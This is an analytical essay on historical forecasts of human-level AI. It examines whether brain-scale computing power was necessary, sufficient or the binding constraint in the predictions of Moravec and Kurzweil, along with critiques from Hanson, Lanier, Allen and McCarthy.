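Moravec was cautious about whether computing power would be sufficient. In 1976 he wrote that a million small computers "should permit" human equivalence, and that ten years of falling prices would put it "within reach". In 1978 he wrote of achieving it "perhaps by the next decade". He devoted much of the first essay to connecting and programming a million processors, and admitted that his plans for the software were only partly worked out. In 2004 he explained that he had expected the growing computer to serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms", with people developing the software while they built the machine.

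### Dates for hardware and dates for AI, 1988 to 1999

The hardware dates in *Mind Children* assumed that computers would keep improving at the same rate. The book also mentions human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028, and readers have since disagreed about whether Moravec meant computers with enough power or computers with human-level intelligence. In his 1991 essay, Moravec explained why reasoning programs had done well despite a shortage of compute. He wrote that rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that the parts of the brain that do it are badly organised, and that people are not very good at it. His estimate of ten trillion operations per second was for copying the whole brain, including the much older machinery for seeing and moving, and a program that only reasoned might need far less.

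In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec wrote of past progress that the performance of AI machines "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers get faster hardware. He also forecast that hardware to match the brain would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. This forecast gives a date for human-level AI only if the past pattern holds up to human level. Moravec did assume this, though loosely. Later in the paper he expected computers to master even the most natural human skills "within another half century", or by about 2048, roughly twenty years after the hardware.

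His evidence for the first statement was a series of computer-vision tasks that needed increasing amounts of computing power. With 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. With 10 MIPS, it could track complex grey patches, as smart bombs did, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of space. He also expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter, because several programs had done that in about an hour on 10-MIPS machines.

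Moravec pointed out that the methods changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS the best programs were finely hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS programs weighed so many hypotheses, with so many parameters, that learning programs adjusted them better than people could. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way. The good ones of the late 1980s, on 10-MIPS computers, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and trainable programs appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Faster machines may have made learning practical, as Moravec believed, or learning methods may have improved independently over the same years. Even for chess, he credited "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

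Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, went further than the paper's abstract and wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for "the arrival of intelligent machines". The two claims differ because robots can improve in step with their computers for decades while remaining far below human level, and that progress would not show how much other work is needed to reach it.

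The forecast also covers only the computer that runs the finished system, not the factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, that Moravec expected to train it. If $1,000 buys 10^14 instructions per second and price rises in proportion to power, a factory computer costs about $1 million. A company could easily afford that, so training would not delay his dates by much. A researcher with only $1,000 would have to wait ten more years at one doubling a year. Moravec also expected the training to need large sets of examples and "careful human supervision", so even by his own account a brain-scale home computer would not be enough.

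He expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human levels of intelligence by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. According to the line under the title of his *Scientific American* article of the same year, robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He expected brain-scale home computers before 2030, so he was allowing at least ten years, and perhaps twenty, for everything besides hardware.

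### The exchange with Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the 1998 paper in March of that year by asking whose computer determined the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up greatly by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to any researcher, Moravec had to show how fast that computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors, before 1990.

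Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that the nominal power of the special machines was misleading. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. His desktop computer gave him 20, so two of them would have done as well for much less money. He accepted that confiscating the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites would have given the remaining 1 per cent a hundredfold increase in computing power, worth about seven years. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining researchers would still have been better off, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as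 much for each.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields as evidence. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because the work seemed limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge that somebody had to encode. Moravec's examples could not show that faster computers would help with those problems.

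Moravec called it a "giant mistake" to think that programs could achieve full intelligence by copying only conscious thought. He wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also speed up as hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly, but he said that bigger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet undertaken. He therefore treated knowledge as a second requirement alongside compute.

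When pressed, Moravec conceded a limit to the link between compute and progress. If someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight, he was sure that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, his estimate for the brain, so he was granting that brain-scale compute would not have been sufficient in 1998 if it had arrived suddenly and in few hands. But "under current circumstances" he thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He also expected that a company such as Microsoft could speed up its research by giving its staff more compute, though not in proportion to the increase, and that competition would lead firms to the best trade-off between faster computers and more researchers.

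### The staffing model

Four days later, on 28 March, Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a standard workstation with full support, and that the workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a computer's power is proportional to its cost, and that the price of computing halves every year. In this model, a thousand researchers with a workstation each cost $200 million a year and cannot succeed until year 20, when the standard workstation reaches 100 million MIPS. Moravec then replaced researchers with bigger computers in the model.

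| Researchers | Compute for each, relative to a workstation | Hardware ready in year | Researcher-years of work by then | Pace of discovery that each researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 | 2.1 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 | 143 |

The last two columns follow from Moravec's numbers if 1,000 researchers need the full twenty years. In his account, AI arrives in year 19, 17 or 14 only if the smaller team can make all the necessary discoveries by then. He did not believe that ten people could. He wrote that much of the progress in computing had come from hundreds of thousands of workers and that many of their contributions had depended on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if the ten succeeded, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and few applications would be worth that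 until prices had fallen for several more years.

In the model, spending on computers stays at $100 million a year, and the saved salaries are not reinvested. Adding those salaries to the computer budget would bring each of the earlier dates forward by at most a year, because doubling the budget gains only one year.

The model assumes that 100 million MIPS is necessary. Whether compute is the binding constraint depends on how long the discoveries take, which Moravec left out. If 1,000 researchers needed thirty years to make them, faster computers would save no time unless they also made the researchers faster.

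Hanson replied that a complete model has to specify how many steps of trial and error AI needs, how much each one costs, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. A production function that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of MIPS and researchers would be better still. One could then work out the best research plan from that function and the expected improvement in hardware. He pointed out that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

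Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, the answer to Hanson's question can change the date of AI by years. Suppose that the yearly rate of successful trials is N^(1 − a) × M^a, where N is the number of researchers, M is the MIPS each of them has and a is the weight of compute, and that 1,000 researchers would finish their discoveries in year 20. Total spending on computers is the same in all four scenarios, so N × M is too in any given year. If a is 0.5, the rate depends only on N × M, so ten researchers would also finish in year 20, six years after their hardware was ready. If a is 0.7, ten researchers would finish in about year 16, nearly four years sooner than 1,000 would. If a is 0.3, they would need until about year 29.

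Moravec's view of compute as the pacing factor suggests a high a in this formula, while his doubts about the team of ten suggest a low one. These views are consistent if compute and researchers are hard to substitute for each other. Compute could then be the binding constraint for a thousand people with workstations, and people the binding constraint for ten with supercomputers. Moravec's remark about other bottlenecks also suggests this, but neither he nor Hanson estimated such a function.

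### Other objections in 1998

In April, Wlodzislaw Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, contributed to the commentary that Hanson had opened. He wrote that he was surprised to see so much emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and little had come of it. He doubted that speed and memory would solve the classic problems of AI, such as representing complex knowledge, time and space, or building the huge stores of facts that common sense relies on. "Speed is just one necessary condition," he wrote, and the other was the proper structure of the machine. He did not think simulating the brain would avoid the problem, because researchers could model only a few neurons well or many neurons crudely, and did not yet know the connections or functions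 of many parts of the brain.

Duch thus accepted the necessity claim and rejected sufficiency. Moravec answered that scale still mattered much more than most AI researchers believed. He asked whether a mouse could reach human intelligence with a brain only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and said that AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument for necessity, at least for machines organised like brains, but it does not answer Duch's objection to sufficiency. Moravec himself had written in 1976 that elephants have brains about six times the size of a human one and killer whales seven times, so size alone does not produce human abilities. He had attributed the human advantage to culture, which is a form of learned content.

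Moravec then repeated that he saw "compelling evidence" that processing power set the pace of progress for the research robots around him. In the 1980s they could not reliably cross a room, and by 1998 they were driving across the country. This time he limited the claim to robots, where his evidence was strongest.

Other readers questioned the hardware side:

- Paul Hughes argued that structures inside each neuron might do some of the computing, which would raise the brain estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his method started from what a whole retina does, so it already covered every mechanism inside it.
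- Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that a $20 programmable chip could replace each of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. For less than $6,000, a desktop computer would then match Deep Blue and could also be reprogrammed for other tasks. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. Moravec welcomed the idea of special hardware but did not take up that conclusion. Thirty such upgrades would have reached his brain estimate for under $180,000, though only if the chips had worked as well on other problems as on chess.
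- David Villa asked why nobody should spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI now, if only to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec thought that the true cost would be hundreds of millions at least, and that no one in power saw enough reason to pay it. Money buys only a linear increase in compute, while time brings an exponential one. He preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

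In the last reply, Moravec gave a date for AI itself, twenty years before the earliest one in *Robot*. He made the remark in passing and did not say how the software would be ready by then.

### Why he expected software to follow

Moravec was optimistic about software because evolution had produced intelligence without understanding it. In 1976 he stressed that it had done so more than once. The common ancestor of octopuses and people had only a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus in a film by Jacques Cousteau worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl to reach a lobster. Birds solve some learning problems better than most mammals, using parts of the brain that mammals don't have. He argued that if evolution had reached intelligence by several routes, it should be easier to build than people assumed.

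He also argued that the search need not be hopelessly long. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a designer can build small assemblies first and then combine them. With ten options for each of 20 parts, there are 10^20 complete designs. Choosing the parts in four groups of five means examining only 400,000 combinations, plus a little planning. The result is usually less efficient than the best design and uses more parts. More computing power therefore speeds up each trial and makes wasteful designs practical.

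In the Hanson exchange, Moravec estimated that evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, counting all the failures, and said engineers had already covered much of that ground. He concluded that a "feasible (but non-zero!)" amount of engineering trial and error should be enough. He argued that every step in evolution was small and useful to the animal that had it, so a path of small improvements exists. He added that engineers can cheat by "occasionally peeking at the biological answers".

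At a million trials a day, 10^18 trials would take 2.7 billion years. The project's feasibility therefore depends on how many trials foresight and copying save, which Moravec did not estimate. He also did not say how much computing one trial requires, which later writers have tried to work out.

Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* estimates the speed of progress by comparing the largest nervous systems of each geological period with the memory of large computers since 1940. Computers gained about as much in a decade as nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so technology seemed to be "re-evolving mind" ten million times faster. At that rate, four decades of robot development would cover the 400 million years of vertebrate evolution that Moravec wanted to retrace. But the comparison is between bits of memory and numbers of neurons, so it measures the growth of hardware and doesn't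 answer the question of whether software would keep up.

Moravec's answer was that an industry would do the work. He described four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Generation | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS | lizard | follows programs for almost any simple chore |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | mouse | learns from success and failure |
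| Third | 5 million MIPS | monkey | rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | human | abstracts and generalises |

Each generation would have to make a profit, which would pay for the next. This path "demands no great theories or insights (helpful though they can be)", he wrote, and designers would hand over more and more of the search to their computers. He thought robots were better suited to it than office computers, because a robot has to deal with the physical world itself, while an office computer can leave the hard parts of a problem to its user.

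Moravec's plan required much more than computing power. He expected the third generation's simulators to need the work of thousands of programmers and experience gathered by robots. In 2000 only about ten thousand commercial mobile robots were at work, and the companies that made them were struggling or had closed. Customers wanted robots that could run for six months without a serious mistake. Moravec hoped the first generation of his robots would arrive by about 2010. Computers with 5,000 MIPS were cheap by then, but nobody was selling a robot that could do almost any simple chore.

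### Which claims he made

By 2000 Moravec had also softened the necessity claim. His brain estimate was for programs that imitate small groups of neurons. Imitating every neuron would take more compute, perhaps a lot more, but less understanding. Imitating larger groups would take less compute but much more ingenuity. He granted that a very abstract program might produce humanlike intelligence on existing computers, but said that nobody knew, and that writing it might take geniuses a lifetime or be beyond human ability.

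| Claim | When he made it | The version he defended | His qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Implied from 1976; a premise of the 1998 staffing model | People need roughly brain-scale compute to build human-level AI in a practical way | Cleverer designs could use less; reasoning alone may need far less than perception |
| Sufficient | Hinted at in 1976; clearest from 1998 to 2000 | Human-level AI follows the hardware after ten or twenty years of trial and error | Needs training data, factory computers and a large robot industry; a sudden supply of compute would expose other bottlenecks |
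| Binding | Throughout, from 1976 | More compute would speed up AI more than anything else, above all in vision and robotics | "Under current circumstances"; gains less than proportional to the compute; too few researchers would also hold AI back |

The dates in *Robot* can't refute Moravec's sufficiency claim until the 2040s. His 1998 hope of "AI around 2020" has already failed by his own standard, which included a robot that could move freely through the world.

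## What Kurzweil claimed

Kurzweil claimed less for hardware than Moravec did. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human brain, or of a whole nation of brains, would not automatically have human abilities. He called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said the organisation and content of the machine, "the software of intelligence", was also critical. He repeated the phrase six months later in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier.

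He took the same position in his books. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he wrote that matching the brain's capacity would not by itself give computers the flexibility of human intelligence, and that software was equally important. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has one chapter on achieving the brain's computing capacity and another on achieving its software. By 2008, in his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he ranked software above processing power.

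Read literally, the phrase means that computing power was necessary, but Kurzweil did not give a firm number for how much. He expected programs that reproduce what a cluster of neurons does, without copying each neuron, to need about a thousandth of the computing the neurons could theoretically perform. Applied to the whole brain, that would reduce his estimate from 2 × 10^16 calculations per second to 2 × 10^13, a fifth of Moravec's 1998 estimate. The $1,000 computer would then arrive about ten years earlier. So he thought human-level AI needed enough computing power to run the brain's methods in some efficient form, and 2 × 10^16 was closer to a safe upper figure than to a minimum.

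### Hardware by 2020, software by 2029

Kurzweil gave hardware and software separate dates. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online magazine Edge from 2001 or early 2002 (he gives his age as 53), he recalled that *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) had ended with machines matching human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. He said his view had basically not changed. His later forecasts are more exact.

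| Text | Brain-scale hardware for about $1,000 | Software or human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | about 2020 | machines pass forms of the Turing test by 2029 |
| Essay, January 2001 | about 2020, or 2023 | no single date; complete brain maps by the 2020s |
| Reply to Lanier, July 2001 | by 2020 | around 2030 |
| Edge talk, 2001 or early 2002 | in about 20 years | within 30 years |
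| *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | by the end of the 2010s | models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s; Turing test by the end of the 2020s |
| *Scientific American*, 2008 | around 2020 | "largely mastered" by 2029 |

In the Turing test, a judge holds a conversation in writing and tries to tell the machine from a person.

On these dates, software determines when human-level AI arrives. Getting the hardware five years earlier would only have lengthened the wait for software from ten years to fifteen. A rich laboratory would wait even longer, because Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. Software is therefore the binding constraint on the arrival date from the start of his forecast, and after 2020 it is the only thing missing even for someone with $1,000 to spend. He expected the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains by 2029, so his forecast ends with a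 large hardware overhang.

Compute still had an indirect role. In 2001 Kurzweil expected brain-scanning projects to speed up as computers approached the brain's power, and in 2008 he wrote that massive computation was the main element in sharper brain imaging. If so, more compute in 2005 might have brought AI forward by speeding up neuroscience, though he did not estimate by how much.

### Why he thought he could date the software

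Kurzweil's mathematics covers only hardware. His 2001 model assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. Each feeds the other, so both grow exponentially. He then added spending on computers, which was also growing exponentially, and the growth rate itself began to rise. He fitted the result to 49 machines from the twentieth century:

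calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 × 10^9 for the year 2000 and reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023. Its implied doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2020. The model has no term for algorithms, brains or learning, so it can predict when computers will reach a given level of computing power, but not when they will reach human-level intelligence.

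Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain science, where he saw a second trend. He believed that the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year. He proposed to scan a brain in enough detail to see its connections, work out the method that each region uses, and write programs that do the same job. Scanning could start with a frozen brain cut into very thin slices. Later, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record every neuron from close up, using technology he expected to be ready by about 2030.

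His best example of the second step was software by the engineer Lloyd Watts, based on findings about more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. It could pick out one speaker against background noise, which speech recognisers of the time could not do.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design had to be fairly simple, because the genome is small. In his reply to Lanier he put the genome's useful information at 23 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word. He said that the brain's wiring contains a million times more, with randomness and learning supplying the rest. Within the previous year, in the January essay, he had put the initial design of the brain at about 100 million bytes. Either figure is a weak guide to the difficulty of the work, because a genome relies on the chemistry of a living cell to carry out its instructions. Someone who has the instructions without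 the chemistry may still have most of the problem to solve.

Kurzweil's most frequent precedent was the human genome project. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and thought the rest would take centuries. If the yearly output doubles each year, a job of that size takes about fourteen years, and the project did finish on time. But the biochemists knew exactly how many letters they had to read. There is no comparable count for understanding the brain, so nobody could predict a finishing date even with a reliable doubling time.

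His third trend, the productivity of programmers, was slower. From forty years of writing software, he estimated that it doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. His evidence was that three or four of his people could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. Those numbers imply a twelvefold to sixteenfold gain, or a doubling every six to seven years, which fits his estimate. The estimate contributes little to his forecast of 2029, which depends on his claims about the brain. Productivity that doubles every six years rises about 28-fold between 2001 and 2030, but Kurzweil never said how large a programming job human-level AI was.

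### Sufficiency with a lag?

Kurzweil's forecast relied on brain research as well as computing power, although his dates alone suggest that sufficient computing power would lead to AI about ten years later. By his account, AI would still have arrived around 2029 if computers had stopped getting cheaper in 2020 but brain research had continued as he expected. If brain research had stopped instead, he would have had to fall back on other methods, however cheap computers became.

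Kurzweil also told Lanier that people would not simply set up a huge evolutionary algorithm and let human-level intelligence evolve, an approach that would have made compute almost sufficient by itself. He agreed that such a search would get stuck on designs that no small change could improve. Moravec relied much more on trial and error, which he expected computers to increasingly take over.

Kurzweil connected the two dates through his law of accelerating returns, the theory that technology develops like an evolutionary process and speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next. If chips and neuroscience both follow this law, a forecaster can use the hardware date to estimate how far neuroscience will have advanced by then, even if progress in neither field causes progress in the other.

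The argument therefore depends mostly on the law, and Kurzweil accepted a condition on its use. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that nobody may extend an exponential trend without checking that methods exist to sustain it and will not run out. For hardware, he could name three-dimensional circuits and several other candidates to succeed the flat chip. For software, his candidate was reverse engineering the brain, so his forecast should be judged partly on how that went.

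### Lanier's objection: software does not keep up

Lanier (2000) attacked the link between hardware and software in *One Half a Manifesto*, eight months before Kurzweil's reply. He counted among his colleagues' mistaken beliefs the idea that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He wrote that people wrote software hardly any better as computers got much faster, and called this the "Great Shame" of computer science.

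His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour. On a far more powerful laptop it now ran overnight. He gave several reasons:

- Many algorithms take more than twice as long when a problem doubles in size, so growing collections of data can eat up the gain from faster processors.
- The parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, which created a bottleneck.
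- Large programs are brittle. They accumulate old code whose pieces do not quite fit together, and programmers in a hurry make this worse.

He added that fast-changing software tends not to change very much, just as germs soon become resistant to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome all this "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

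Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, put the objection more briefly, writing that faster chips do not necessarily get smarter. Kurzweil answered in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that machines were already getting smarter, and described talking to a German speaker through a system that translated both sides of the conversation aloud.

Kurzweil replied to Lanier that anyone who thought old software was better should try to do a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said programs felt slow because users kept asking for more functions. He also argued that the methods in his own field of pattern recognition, such as neural networks, organise themselves from examples, so they can become complex without being brittle like rules that a programmer writes one by one.

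He also compared speech recognisers by price. In 1985, a $5,000 recogniser had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 recogniser had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech. Multiplying the hundredfold fall in price by the hundredfold growth in vocabulary gives a crude estimate of a 10,000-fold gain in sixteen years.

How much of that gain came from better software depends on how fast hardware improved. Lanier thought computing speed for a given cost doubled every year and a half. That would make hardware about 1,600 times faster over the period and leave a factor of six for software, or one doubling every six years. At Kurzweil's one-year doubling, hardware alone would have improved 65,000-fold, and software would seem to have got worse. The example cannot settle the dispute, because the software and the machines changed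 together. A fair test would run old and new programs on the same computer.

Lanier and Kurzweil agreed that faster hardware would not be enough, but they disagreed about whether anyone could predict when the missing intellectual achievements would come. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier doubted that fundamental intellectual achievement was speeding up at all, and asked whether Kurzweil's curves came from an arbitrary choice of milestones. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer with every point he added. That is a good answer for the price of computing, which anyone can measure, but a much weaker one for ideas, because the forecaster has to decide what counts as a point.

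### Allen's objection: the brain gets harder

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get that software from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045, when Kurzweil expected the singularity, his term for a change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of history.

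Their main argument was a "complexity brake". The more closely neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Duplicating the brain is hard for the same reason, since a perfect scan is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He also returned to the genome, arguing that Allen and Greaves could not be right that every structure in the brain is unique. The genome is far too small to specify so many designs, he said, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times.

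That reply reduces the amount there is to understand, but it does not remove the brake. Suppose that researchers' ability to study the brain doubles every year, as Kurzweil hoped, and that each new level of understanding takes ten times as much work as the one before. Progress would then be steady, at one level about every 3.3 years, or about ten levels between 2011 and 2045. Whether that is enough depends on how many levels there are, which neither side claimed to know. AI Impacts similarly complained that the statements in Allen's essay about the speed of progress were too qualitative to show that people would miss a particular date.

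The biologist P. Z. Myers reported that Kurzweil expected the brain's basic principles to be understood within one decade, and Kurzweil replied that he had said two. Myers (2010) answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the difference didn't matter, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond a general appeal to exponential growth.

Allen and Greaves's view of brain science has held up better than their view of the third route, building an equivalent of the brain from scratch. They thought AI research was far from doing this and unlikely to speed up. Within a few years, neural networks trained on large collections of examples had overtaken older methods in image and speech recognition, and similar networks later learned to converse and write programs. The networks' designers did not need the detailed brain science that Allen and Greaves had shown to be slow.

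### What became of the brain route

In July 2001 Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by 2031. In 1986 biologists had published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and in April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has roughly 1.5 million times that volume. If the volume that researchers can map doubled every year from 2025, they would finish a human brain in about 2045. All of these maps came from thin slices of dead tissue, and the robots that Kurzweil expected to scan living brains from inside the capillaries do not exist.

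Mapping a brain has also proved to be only a first step towards simulating it. Forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, nobody has built a simulation from it that reproduces everything the worm does, which supports what Allen and Greaves wrote about duplication. The European Union's Human Brain Project set out in 2013 to simulate a human brain and ended in 2023 without doing so. Watts had more success with his work on hearing, founding a company, Audience, whose noise-suppressing chips went into mobile phones. But speech recognition moved to neural networks that learn from huge numbers of recordings and don't contain his model of the auditory system.

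The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 use a few general ideas taken from the brain. Their units derive from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Image-recognition networks took their layered structure from experiments on the visual cortex of cats around 1960. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues argued that neuroscience had contributed more than this. They pointed to a DeepMind program that learned to play video games partly by replaying stored experiences, much as the hippocampus seems to.

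That is still far from copying the brain region by region. Most current language systems use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 to improve machine translation. Developers train it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Neuroscientists have not established that brains learn this way. Almost none of this software came from the boom in brain scanning that Kurzweil counted on.

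Kurzweil never said that reverse engineering the brain was the only route, and another passage of the 2001 essay has proved much more accurate. It described training massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to model language and the knowledge in written documents. He expected computers to be able to read by the 2010s, after which people could have them read "all of the world's literature". Companies now build language models in a fairly similar way, though they also train them on vast amounts of ordinary web text. Kurzweil listed training networks on documents as one of several possibilities and called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

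### Neural networks and the 2024 explanation

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil attributed the success of neural networks mainly to the falling price of computation. Neural networks date from the 1950s, but in his view they were impractical for decades because computers were too weak to train large enough ones. He has also recounted that, as a teenager in the 1960s, he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had invented an early neural network called the perceptron. Rosenblatt thought that feeding the output of one layer into another would overcome the perceptron's weaknesses, but he had not yet tried it.

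This is a binding-constraint claim, and it is stronger than anything Kurzweil wrote about compute in 2001. It also reverses his order of events. The two-step forecast had the hardware ready about a decade before the method, while the 2024 explanation puts the method half a century before the hardware. Some of the difference comes from what counts as the method. Rosenblatt's idea of stacking layers is old, but an effective way to train them became widely known only in the 1980s, and the transformer dates from 2017. What a network has learned is also software, and it did not exist until someone had paid for the training.

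Kurzweil did not go on to say that compute was sufficient. When the *Observer* asked him in June 2024 what AI still lacked, he named more computing power first and expected it to improve memory for context, common-sense reasoning and social interaction. He then said AI also needed better algorithms and more data.

He also kept the date of 2029. In 2001 his forecast relied on understanding the brain, and by 2024 it relied on larger neural networks with better algorithms and more data. If machines reach human level by then, Kurzweil will have been right about the year, but that would be little evidence for the method he first used to predict it.

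## Was brain-scale compute necessary?

The strongest denial came from John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory where Moravec was working. Moravec dated his essay on raw power 12 May 1976. On 29 May, McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if they were "well enough programmed", and might manage human-level vision too. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would reach that level even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for.

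In his next note, McCarthy conceded that "the shortest path" to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. So he rejected the claim that every possible program would need that much computing power, but left room for the weaker claim about the programs people could realistically find.

McCarthy also disputed Moravec's statement that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, calling it "simply false". He wrote that, by Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer should need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points completely, and the newer KL-10 less than nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If slow machines were the only obstacle, he could have run such a program over a weekend and shown people the result.

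That is a fair test of whether the program existed, and in 1976 nobody had one to run. It is a weaker answer to Moravec's complaint about the pace of research, because a programmer who needed 50 pictures to judge each change would have waited more than two weeks for the results, even on the faster machine.

McCarthy held to his view for three decades. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) rejected the idea of a Moore's law for AI, which he attributed to Kurzweil. He did not think that the next thousandfold increase in computer speed or bigger neural networks would bring human-level AI, and guessed that it might take five years or 500. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

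His reason was that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers have not understood the mechanism that lets people do the task efficiently. Chess programs examined vastly more positions than a human player does, and he expected later programs to reach human level with far less computation. He wanted programs that search no more than people do, and he and Tom Costello came close on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order.

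But McCarthy was counting positions, and a person may do a lot of unconscious work on each one. If Moravec was right that Kasparov applied to chess a thirtieth of a brain capable of 10^14 instructions per second, three minutes' thought took about 6 × 10^14 instructions, or six trillion for each of a hundred positions.

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, argued that 10^14 operations per second, about what one or two good gaming cards provide, would probably be enough to run a human-level system at human speed. That still matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, and it is a hundred million times faster than the machine McCarthy had in mind.

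### The argument from the brain

Anyone who wants to defend the strict claim has to argue from the brain, the one human-level system that everybody accepts. The argument needs three premises:

1. The brain performs about N operations per second.
2. It wastes few of them.
3. No program could do the same work with far fewer.

If all of them hold, a machine that thinks at human speed needs roughly N operations per second.

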